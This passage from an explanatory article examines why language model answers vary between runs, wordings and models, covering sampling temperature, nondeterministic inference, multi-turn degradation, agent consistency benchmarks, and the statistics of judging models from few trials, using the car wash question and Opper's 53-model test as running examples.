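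Even this narrower comparison is uncertain. It rests on 50 conversations, each with a different person, and the standard errors are 7.1 points for the people and 6.0 for GLM-5.1. The 11-point gap between them could easily be chance, though the gap between the people and the median model is harder to attribute to chance. The results also varied a lot by product. Most models beat the people at identifying the dog treats, but all but one failed every time on the travel mug, which the people identified in 18% of attempts. The researchers ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the models might do better at higher settings.

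Another test helps explain the human advantage. When the models read the people's conversations and picked a product based on them, their median score rose to 49.5%. They could draw the right conclusion from good answers, but their own questions had not produced such answers. In the cost comparison, their r was low. This may also be why longer conversations helped so little. Qwen3.5-9B's conversations ran several turns longer than GPT-5.4's, but it identified the right product only 15.8% of the time, compared with 12.9% for GPT-5.4.

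Skill at the task itself was a poor guide to this ability. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on an ordinary shopping test with complete instructions, but the average position they gave the intended product ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, where 0 is last and 1 is first. The absolute figures changed when the researchers altered part of the simulated user, so the large spread between similarly skilled models is more useful for interpreting a casual test.

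### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by cutting 600 complete instructions into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

One of the instructions is a math problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A system that answers at this point will say three hours. If the user then adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, Jay's net rate drops to 12 an hour and the answer becomes five hours. But the wrong answer is already part of the text the model is continuing.

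Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived one piece at a time. Models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, kept 95.1% of their original score, so splitting the instruction did little harm by itself. Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to early assumptions, as the models tended to give full answers too soon and then rely on them.

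Splitting the instructions into pieces mainly made the models less reliable. The researchers ran each instruction ten times and took the 90th percentile of the scores as a model's best performance. Best performance fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it achieved with the complete instruction. So a tester who supplies a missing detail after a poor answer is setting a harder test than one who types the whole request in a new chat.

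There is some dispute about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models have the ability but misjudge what the user means. Adding a second system that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions recovered a significant part of the loss. But misreading doesn't seem to be the only cause. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations where the user revised or withdrew earlier instructions. The models did better when given a correct statement of the final request, but still worse than when they received the task in a single message.

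Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Targeted training can help more. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on instructions that arrived in pieces.

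These conversations are all artificial, and Laban and colleagues think they probably understate the problem, since the simulated user always supplies everything the model needs and never wanders off the subject. They may also overstate it, because few real users would split a request into so many parts. This is less of a concern because the two models tested on this point already became much less reliable when an instruction came in just two pieces.

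### Why different models often answer alike

Despite these many sources of difference, Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give similar answers to open requests, and that a single model tends to repeat itself. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, and the answers reportedly formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

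Schaeffer and colleagues, who collected the river metaphors described above, dispute part of this. In their data, 13.6% of answers mentioned a weaver, fewer than mentioned a sculptor or a pickpocket. The original team also shared answers from 43 models with them, and 90.2% of those answers used a river while only 3.3% used weaving. They therefore see one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so this topic makes the models look more alike than most would.

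Schaeffer and colleagues also question the measure of similarity. Jiang and colleagues used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists match. They counted scores above 0.8 as very similar, and compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, and 20% to 32% of these also scored above 0.8. The original pairs still did so two to three times as often, so some real similarity probably remains. Without a matching set of answers written by people, nobody can tell whether that similarity is unusual.

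These findings are compatible with the differences between systems, because models that learned from similar text can share a favourite answer and still present it differently. In the newer time data, the models largely agreed on the river metaphor but differed in how many metaphors they gave when asked for "a metaphor". Of the 750 answers, 132 offered several metaphors instead of one, and most of these came from 5 of the 15 models.

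The car wash question has the same mixture, since most models in *The Model Says Walk* defaulted to walking. The similarity studies also send every model the same request with nothing added, while people compare products with different system prompts, memories and settings.

Chance also makes answers differ. Suppose two models each use a river in 80.5% of their metaphors for time. If a tester takes one answer from each, only one of the two will contain a river 31% of the time (2 × 0.805 × 0.195).

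## Why the answer changes between runs and between wordings

The software usually picks each token partly by chance, a process called *sampling*, so two people who send the same text to the same model can get different replies. Answers can also change when people ask for the same thing in different words. When a tester compares two screenshots, both effects may contribute to the difference.

### Temperature

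A model starts by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a number the developer or programmer chooses. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens more strongly, while a high one brings the probabilities closer together.

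Suppose a reply to the car wash question must begin with one of two tokens, "walk" with a score of 2 or "drive" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "walk" is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, so the probability of "drive" is 0.27. The chance that two runs begin differently is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.39.

| Temperature | P("walk") | P("drive") | Chance that two runs begin differently |
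|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 47% |

The model's scores are the same in every row, and "walk" scores highest. But at a temperature of 1, two testers would get opposite first words about two times in five.

Sampling makes much less difference when one token is far ahead. If the gap between the two scores were 5 instead of 1, "walk" would have a probability of 0.99 at a temperature of 1 and still 0.92 at a temperature of 2. There was probably a large gap like this in Jo's car wash experiments. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no system prompt failed in all 20 runs.

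### How an early token steers the rest

Because each token depends on the ones before it, a difference in the first word can affect the whole reply. In Jo's follow-up experiment, the longer system prompt contained instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to state its conclusion first. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four STAR headings, correctly identifying that the car has to be at the car wash. The opening had already set the recommendation, even though the reasoning after it was correct. One reply can't show how often this happens, but it fits the wider result that the same model was right in all 100 runs when the STAR instructions stood alone and the reasoning came first.

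A model that thinks before answering produces many more tokens, and chance can affect each one. Small differences may grow, for instance if one run starts by considering the short distance and another the dirty car. They may also disappear, because different lines of thought can lead to the same answer and a model sometimes corrects its own mistakes.

The same applies to agents, which work in many steps and add the result of each step to the text they continue from. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and at each step the agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake that would ruin the task. If it never repairs a mistake, it succeeds in

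0.98⁵⁰ = 36% of runs.

If it notices and repairs four mistakes out of five, the risk per step falls to 0.4%, and it succeeds in

0.996⁵⁰ = 82% of runs.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which real steps rarely are. But it shows that an agent's ability to recover from mistakes can matter as much as its skill at any single step. A test with one short question hardly measures that ability.

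### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

At a temperature of 0, the softmax formula would divide by zero, so the software skips random sampling and picks the token with the highest score. In theory, the same prompt should then produce the same text every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI developer Thinking Machines, describes a test of this. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, with thinking off, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

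All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the replies.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer could keep only three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 would give 1,230 after rounding, and so would adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,230 + 8 would round to 1,240. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such sums. The errors are usually too small to matter, but when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, an error can change which one the model picks. The two replies then continue from different texts.

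Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time, even though the chip does many calculations at once. Many people blame the order of the calculations on parts of the chip finishing unpredictably, but Thinking Machines argues that this isn't what happens when a language model answers a request.

The more important cause is how many requests a server handles together. To save time, the server groups requests from several users into a batch, and the fastest way to do the sums depends on the batch size. When traffic changes, the batch size changes, and so can the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is, although no text passes between users.

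Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition stays the same for every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time to produce 1,000 short replies rose from 26 seconds to 55, then fell to 42 after the company improved one of the operations. The company attributes much of the slowdown to code that had not yet been fully optimised.

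The experiment counted replies as different if their wording differed, even if they gave the same answer. Queens is part of New York City, so the first split didn't affect whether the reply was correct. On the car wash question, rounding could reverse the recommendation if "walk" and "drive" were almost equally likely, but not if one was clearly more likely. Identical replies wouldn't make the system more accurate, because a model that slightly favours "walk" would be wrong every time.

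### What a tester can still control

Many current models no longer let users set the temperature. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to run every model at temperature 0, but the reasoning models didn't offer that setting, so they ran those models with each provider's default settings.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that a programmer can set Claude Sonnet 4.6's temperature, but doing so turns off its extended thinking. Jo's 100 correct answers out of 100 therefore came from the model with extended thinking off, and someone who tries the same question with it on is testing a different setup.

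The main setting users can still change on many reasoning models is how much the model thinks. This can affect how well the model does, but it doesn't remove the randomness from its answers. People who run an openly available model on their own hardware can also set the temperature to 0 and fix the order of addition, as Thinking Machines did. Most people who test a commercial chatbot can't do either, so they can only find out how much its answer varies by asking again in a new chat.

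### How consistent agents are on repeated tasks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, giving each agent every task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The team used 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

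Their measure of outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs in which the agent completed a given task:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on all five attempts at a task, or fails all five, scores 1 on that task. One or four successes give 0.36, and two or three give 0.04. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages the scores from the two benchmarks, and the averages range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, the formula implies that a system scoring 0.87 had the same outcome every time on roughly 80% to 86% of tasks, compared with only about 30% to 53% for a system scoring 0.55.

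An earlier version of the tracker gives this share directly, because a mistake in the original formula scored a task 0 unless all five runs agreed. An agent's average score was therefore the share of tasks with full agreement. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which still has the old scores, that share ranges from 8 to 20 of the 26 tasks across 13 agents. The agent with full agreement on 8 tasks succeeded in 65.4% of its runs. Trying it once on each task would have given a fair idea of its average success rate but a poor idea of which tasks it could do reliably.

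An agent can score high on consistency by failing the same tasks every time. This is mostly why the least accurate agent on the corrected tracker scored 0.80 despite completing only 16.7% of tasks. Agents with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. Two that each completed about 50% of tasks scored 0.55 and 0.67. Users would find it harder to learn which tasks to avoid giving the agent that scored 0.55.

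Agents also varied in how they went about a task. All 15 were more consistent in the kinds of actions they took than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways of solving a task, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

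Newer models have become more accurate without becoming much more reliable. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model a combined consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. This score also covers the model's actions and use of resources. The tracker describes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, though there were small improvements on τ-bench.

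The evidence covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another harness might make the same model more or less consistent. Using temperature 0 where possible may also have made some agents look more consistent than in normal use. The reasoning models kept their default settings, which makes the comparison between models less certain. The general finding doesn't depend on that comparison, because no agent was close to fully consistent.

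### The dispute over wording

Repeating a prompt shows how much chance affects the answer. If rewording the prompt without changing its meaning makes the answers better or worse, that is a separate problem, because a system that understands a request should do about equally well however the user phrases it.

Early results suggested that language models were far from this ideal. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that small changes in formatting could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and that larger models had the problem too. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues analysed 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks and found that different wordings of the instructions led to very different scores and could change which model ranked higher. Jo's follow-up paper cites both studies to explain why an instruction that works in one prompt may fail in another.

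Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. On multiple-choice questions, researchers often compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and count the most likely option as its choice, without reading the model's reply. On open questions, they may use a program that looks for the answer in a particular format. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in a form the method didn't expect. A new wording may therefore lower the score by changing the form of the answer, even though the model is no less able to answer correctly.

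To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. They scored the replies with the usual methods where these existed, and also had a language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

For example, Gemma 2, a small model from Google, scored between 25% and 90% on the science questions of the ARC-Challenge benchmark, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under the usual scoring, but only about half a point when the language model judged the replies.

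The ranking of models also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured this with a correlation that equals 1 when two templates put the models in the same order. With better scoring, the average correlation for four openly available models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions. Adding three commercial models raised the GPQA figure to 0.90, perhaps because the gaps in skill between the seven models were wider.

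Scoring can be stable without a language model. On a set of mathematics problems, the usual scoring program could recognise when two differently written expressions were equal, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. Poor scoring can also hide real differences, as Jo's first scoring rule did.

### What remains after better scoring

The same study provides the strongest evidence that wording still matters. Hua and colleagues had people check the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates, and counted how often a model got a question right with every template or wrong with every template.

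| Benchmark | Questions with the same result on all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |

This standard is strict, because a question fails it if even one of the 12 results differs. The researchers also checked only one model per benchmark. Still, the models answered without random sampling, and on 12% to 48% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was correct.

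Hua and colleagues treat these figures as further evidence that wording has little effect. That is reasonable for someone who wants an average over many questions. If a new template makes ten answers wrong and ten others right, the average stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. A casual tester usually has only one question, so there are no other answers to offset a change.

The 12 templates also changed only the instructions around a question. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the tasks themselves. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each task with the same meaning, then divided an agent's accuracy on these versions by its accuracy on the originals. An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and scores 0.90 on this measure completes 72% of the reworded ones.

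On the Princeton tracker, agents' scores for handling reworded requests range from 0.76 to 0.96. The worst-affected agent therefore lost about a quarter of its successes, while the least affected lost hardly any. The latest models generally did somewhat better than earlier ones.

These scores probably exaggerate the effect of rewording a little. The researchers cap each ratio at 1, so a lucky result on the reworded tasks can't offset an unlucky one elsewhere. GPT-4o may also have blurred a detail in some of its rewordings, which would make the task harder and not just different. The cap can't explain the whole effect, because the researchers applied the same cap when they made the agents' tools fail at random. In that test, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95, compared with only 2 in the rewording test. All 15 lost more from rewording than from the failing tools.

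Agents may be more sensitive to wording than models answering exam questions because their tasks are longer. For example, a phrase that leads an agent to search for the wrong date affects every later step, while the instructions around a multiple-choice question have fewer opportunities to cause errors.

Other work found smaller or more uneven effects. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested which of two things a model would protect first, such as an unframed watercolour in the rain or a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. The researchers reworded 262 such questions and asked four models each new version four times. They found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first. However, they had discarded any rewording that either of two judges considered faulty, and they warn that the result doesn't extend to every possible rewording.

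*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether four models hold their position when a user puts pressure on them. The broad ranking of the models was stable across three wordings of the same challenge, but each model's decisions to hold firm or give way agreed only moderately. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) covers small models doing routine jobs inside agents. Four wordings were enough to show that a result from a single prompt could be fragile, depending on the combination of task and model size.

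Recent models, when scored carefully, therefore don't fit the early claim that a change of format can shift a model's accuracy by dozens of points. Rewording can still change the answer to a particular question, and it can lower some agents' average success on longer tasks. The effect varies between models, so a tester can't assume that one system is robust because another was. Searching for a better prompt is a different exercise, because the tester is trying to change the result.

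A change after rewording may also be due to chance, which could explain why MotorBiscuit got two different answers from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had a 73% chance of recommending "walk" and a 27% chance of recommending "drive", as in the example with a temperature of 1, then sending the first version twice would still have produced different recommendations 39% of the time.

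## What one answer, or ten, can tell you

A tester who asks a model the car wash question once can only record a pass rate of 0% or 100%, but the true rate is often in between. In February 2026 the startup Opper asked each of 53 models the question once and then ten more times, so its results can be used to check how well a model's single answer predicted its pass rate over the next ten.

### Opper's test of 53 models

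Opper sells access to many companies' models through one service, which it calls a gateway. Wunderlich writes in *About the AI Roundtable* that he wanted a more careful test because people were getting different results and sharing one-off screenshots, which their stored memories and settings may have affected. A Japanese report from Mynavi News, *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」* (2026), gives the publication date as 19 February.

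Each model received the version of the question in which the car wash is 50 metres away, without a system prompt. It had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning in a separate field. All other settings stayed at each provider's defaults, and no model had access to its earlier answers.

In the single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". The ten later runs, 530 calls in total, came out as follows.

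| Right answers out of ten | Number of models | Which |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | Among them DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-OSS 120B |
| 0 | 33 | Among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

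Opper has a commercial interest in how people interpret these results. Wunderlich recommends "context engineering" (giving a model examples and background information), and Opper sells features for it. That is a reason to be cautious about his explanation of the failures. There is less reason to doubt the counts, because Opper lets anyone download the data from every run.

### How much ten runs leave open

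GPT-5 was right in 7 of its 10 runs, but its true pass rate may not be 70%, because a model with a rate of 50% or 90% will also sometimes get 7 right. A *95% confidence interval* is a range of pass rates that fit the result reasonably well. One way to compute it, the *exact binomial interval*, excludes a rate only if a model with that rate would have less than a 2.5% chance of getting the observed result or a more extreme one in the same direction.

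A model with a pass rate of p gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰, which equals 2.5% when p is about 0.69. The 95% interval for a model that got all ten right therefore runs from 69% to 100%. A rate of 60% falls outside it, because a model with that rate would get ten in a row only 0.6% of the time.

| Result | Share right | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
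| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |

One right answer is very weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, because the model could succeed nearly every time or only one time in forty. Ten right answers out of ten are much stronger evidence, but the model could still fail fairly often.

Wunderlich writes that the 33 models in the bottom row never get the question right and that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them". But one of the 33, Perplexity's Sonar, had answered "drive" in his single run. A few of the others might also succeed occasionally, since a model that recommends driving one time in five would still fail ten times in a row 11% of the time.

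Over many tests, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate, so one or two of Opper's 53 could easily miss it.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed share and n is the number of answers. For 10 out of 10 this gives 100% plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that ten runs leave no uncertainty. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this type of formula for large samples, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. They found that its error bars are usually far too narrow on small tests, and they recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones.

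### Whether the results got worse

The models were about as accurate over ten runs each as they were the first time, with 106 right answers in 530 runs (20.0%) compared with 11 in 53 (20.8%). Wunderlich wrote that the results "got worse", since only 5 of the 11 models that succeeded the first time were right in all ten runs. Fewer models succeeded because Wunderlich had changed the standard from one right answer to ten.

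The single run estimated the average this well because its errors almost cancelled out. The 11 models that had said "drive" were right in 82 of their 110 later runs (75%), 28 fewer than if they had always repeated that answer. The 42 that had said "walk" were right in 24 of 420 (6%), 24 more than if they had always repeated theirs.

This wasn't just luck. If each model's true pass rate is its share of right answers over ten runs, asking all 53 models once should produce 10.6 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The spread is small because 38 of the models gave the same answer in all ten runs, so only the other 15 could vary.

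A single answer of "walk" predicted a model's later answers much better than a single "drive" did. Of the 42 models that said "walk", 41 also said it in most of their later runs. The exception was GLM-4.7, which then said "drive" in 6 of 10 runs. Only 8 of the 11 models that first said "drive" did so in most later runs, and Sonar never said it again. When most models get a question wrong, a right answer is more likely to be a fluke than a wrong one.

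### Right at least once, or right every time

Two measures describe a model's chances over several attempts. *pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

In the CAR-bench table of in-car assistants, the "at least once" column corresponds to pass@3 and the "on all three" column to pass^3. The gap between the two measures grows much larger with more attempts.

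| Pass rate on one attempt | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | below 0.01% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 70% | above 99.99% | 2.8% |
| 90% | above 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | above 99.99% | 90% |

A model with a 70% pass rate will almost certainly recommend driving at least once in ten tries, but it is very unlikely to do so all ten times. It would be fair to say both that the model can answer the question and that it can't be relied on to answer it.

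Which measure matters depends on whether someone checks the answers before using them. A programmer who can test each piece of generated code may be happy to generate ten and keep one that works, so pass@k is relevant. If a company sends every answer straight to a customer, pass^k is closer to what it needs to know. Pass@k is also easy to score well on when a question has only two options, since flipping a coin would give a pass@10 of 99.9%.

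A small sample leaves pass^10 much more uncertain than pass@10. If GPT-5's true pass rate were 35%, the bottom of its interval, its pass^10 would be below 0.01%. At 93%, it would be about 50%. Its pass@10 would be above 98% in either case. Ten runs are therefore enough to show that GPT-5 will probably get the question right if someone keeps asking, but they give very little information about how often it would get ten in a row right.

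### The 10,000 people

Opper's human comparison came from Rapidata, whose participants also had to choose between "drive" and "walk". Wunderlich compares the 71.5% who chose "drive" with GPT-5's 7 out of 10 and concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average human.

But GPT-5's percentage measures how one model's answers vary over ten tries, while the human percentage measures how 10,000 people differ when each answers once. In one crowd, every person could have a 71.5% chance of saying "drive" each time they are asked. In another, 71.5% of people could always say "drive" and the rest always say "walk". A poll with one answer per person would look the same in both crowds. But the chance that a randomly chosen person gives ten right answers in a row would be 3.5% in the first crowd and 71.5% in the second.

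Asking each person ten times wouldn't settle this easily, because people remember their previous answers and Opper's models could not.

The setting may also have made people careless. VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* reports that Rapidata places short tasks in apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush, where users can do them instead of watching an advertisement. On Hacker News, a commenter objected that nobody had filtered out people who tap the first option. The user who had posted the test there, felix089, who calls Opper "my startup", replied that Rapidata does screen participants.

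Rapidata has since published a rough measure of how often its participants make mistakes. *Rapidata vs. Prolific* (Teikari, 2026) describes 300 easy questions in which people had to choose the picture that matched a short text. Single answers from Rapidata's participants were right 91.6% of the time, compared with 98.0% on Prolific, a platform that pays people by the hour.

If all of Rapidata's errors came from people tapping at random, those people would account for about 17% of the answers, because half of random taps are right. Removing the same share of random answers from the car wash poll would raise "drive" from 71.5% to about 76%. Carelessness might be more common on a written question than on pictures, but on this evidence it explains only a small part of the 28.5% who chose "walk".

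Wunderlich also ranks the models against the human figure and says that people did better than 48 of the 53. But seven models in his table scored 8 or more, so the number should be 46. Even that is uncertain, because a model with 8 right answers out of 10 has an interval from 44% to 97%. Its true rate could be above or below the human share of 71.5%, which is precise to about one percentage point. People clearly did better than the models with no right answers, but it's unclear how they compare with GPT-5.

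### Telling two models apart

Ten runs are plenty to tell two models apart when the difference is extreme. Gemini 3 Pro was right every time and GPT-5.2 was wrong every time, and two equally good models would almost never split that way by chance.

Smaller gaps can arise by chance. Grok-4 was right in all 10 runs and GPT-5 in 7. If two models with the same pass rate had 3 failures between them, all 3 would fall on one model 21% of the time. Opper's table also lists "Gemini 2.5 Pro" with 4 right answers and "Gemini 2.5 Pro EU" with 2. Judging by the names, these are probably the same model running in different places.

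Suppose one model has a true pass rate of 70% and another has 80%. If a tester runs each ten times, the better model will score higher only 60% of the time. The weaker model will score higher 22% of the time, and the two will tie 18% of the time.

To plan a fairer comparison, a researcher first decides how often to accept a wrong conclusion. A common choice is a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equal models, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if there is one. The number of runs per model is then approximately

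n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For rates of 70% and 80%,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290.

That is 29 times as many runs per model as Opper made. Separating 70% from 75% would take about 1,250 runs, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

### Later reruns

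Later tests of the question have mostly gone back to one answer per model. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks reports 51 runs from 3 May 2026. He used the chat products available to ordinary subscribers and worded the question differently. His version puts the car wash 100 feet away and mentions that the car is dirty, but not that the user wants to wash it. The systems recommended driving in 30 runs and failed in 21. The failure rate was much lower than in Opper's test, but the models, settings and question had all changed, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how much the models had improved.

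On his methodology page, *The Carwash Test*, Horrocks defends using only the first response. He argues that asking "are you sure?" gives the system extra information, and that many real products never get a second turn. This is a good reason not to let a system correct itself within a conversation, but it doesn't rule out asking again in a new chat, where the system would have no extra information.

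The omission affects his conclusions about change. Horrocks reports that DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, after an update, and calls this his most significant finding over time. If the model's pass rate were 50% in both months, it would fail in April and pass in May a quarter of the time. He also reports that Mistral's chatbot answered correctly in two of three modes before a change of model and in none afterwards. If the change made no difference, two successes in six runs would both fall in the first three 20% of the time. The updates may well have had these effects, but one run per mode is weak evidence for them.

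Opper's later polls show how unstable single answers can be. By June 2026 Opper had asked 50 models to choose between fixed options, and counted 36 votes for walking and 13 for driving. In the poll of 35 models, which let them answer in their own words, 22 chose walking and 12 driving. Of the 18 models in both polls, 11 gave different answers, with 7 choosing "drive" only in the open poll and 4 only in the one with fixed options. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been right in all ten February runs, was one of the 7.

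The change of format may explain some of these reversals, but it can't explain those in a smaller poll by Opper, in which four models also answered in their own words. GPT-5.5's answer was "walk" in the smaller poll and "drive" in the poll of 35, while Grok 4.3's answers were the reverse. Comparing these two models would have led to a different conclusion in each poll.

Some answers may also be listed under the wrong model. In the poll of 50, the replies listed under GPT-5.4 pro and Qwen3 Coder 30B, two models from different developers, are almost identical for several sentences. This could be a coincidence, or the gateway could have attached the wrong name to a reply.

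None of these reruns includes a model released since September 2026, so they can't show whether the newest systems answer the question reliably.

### A thousand runs of one question

Asking a model the same question more times gives a better estimate of how often it gets that question right. People who share the car wash question usually care about a broader ability, such as common sense, and the number of different questions matters more for measuring that.

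Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and the test score as an estimate of the model's average pass rate over that set. With n questions and K runs of each, the *standard error*, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true average, is

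standard error = √[(V + W/K) / n]

V is the variance in the model's pass rate from question to question, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs make W/K smaller but don't change V. Only adding questions reduces both parts.

In Miller's worked example, the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A tester limited to 1,000 answers could divide them up in several ways.

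| Questions | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 28.9 percentage points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 |

Ten runs of a single question would have a standard error of 31.6 points, and the other 990 runs in the top row lower it by less than 3 points. If 700 of those 1,000 runs were right, the tester would know the pass rate on that question to within about 3 points, but would still know very little about the skill.

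The car wash question became famous because chatbots got it wrong, so a score on it probably underestimates how well models answer everyday questions in general. Repeating the question can't correct this. Researchers need many questions, chosen by a stated method. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* provides 1,145 for this particular kind of mistake.

Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller cites DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. When he accounted for this, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, which is what he would expect from a test with about a ninth as many questions, all independent.

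Likewise, a model that answers several rewordings of the car wash question correctly in one set-up may still fail in another. In *The Model Says Walk*, GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving, the right answer, on all six phrasings. In Opper's test, a model of that name was right only 1 time in 10. The paper compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, while Opper had it write out its reasoning.

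Different models can also give the same answer. Horrocks found that GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 gave the same wrong answer, word for word, when thinking was off. He suspects a shared path behind the four names. If he is right, these four failures are closer to one observation than to four. This is also a reason to be careful with Wunderlich's suggestion that agreement among five leading models is a stronger signal than one answer. The suggestion holds when the models' mistakes are independent, but in Opper's poll 36 of 49 models agreed on "walk".

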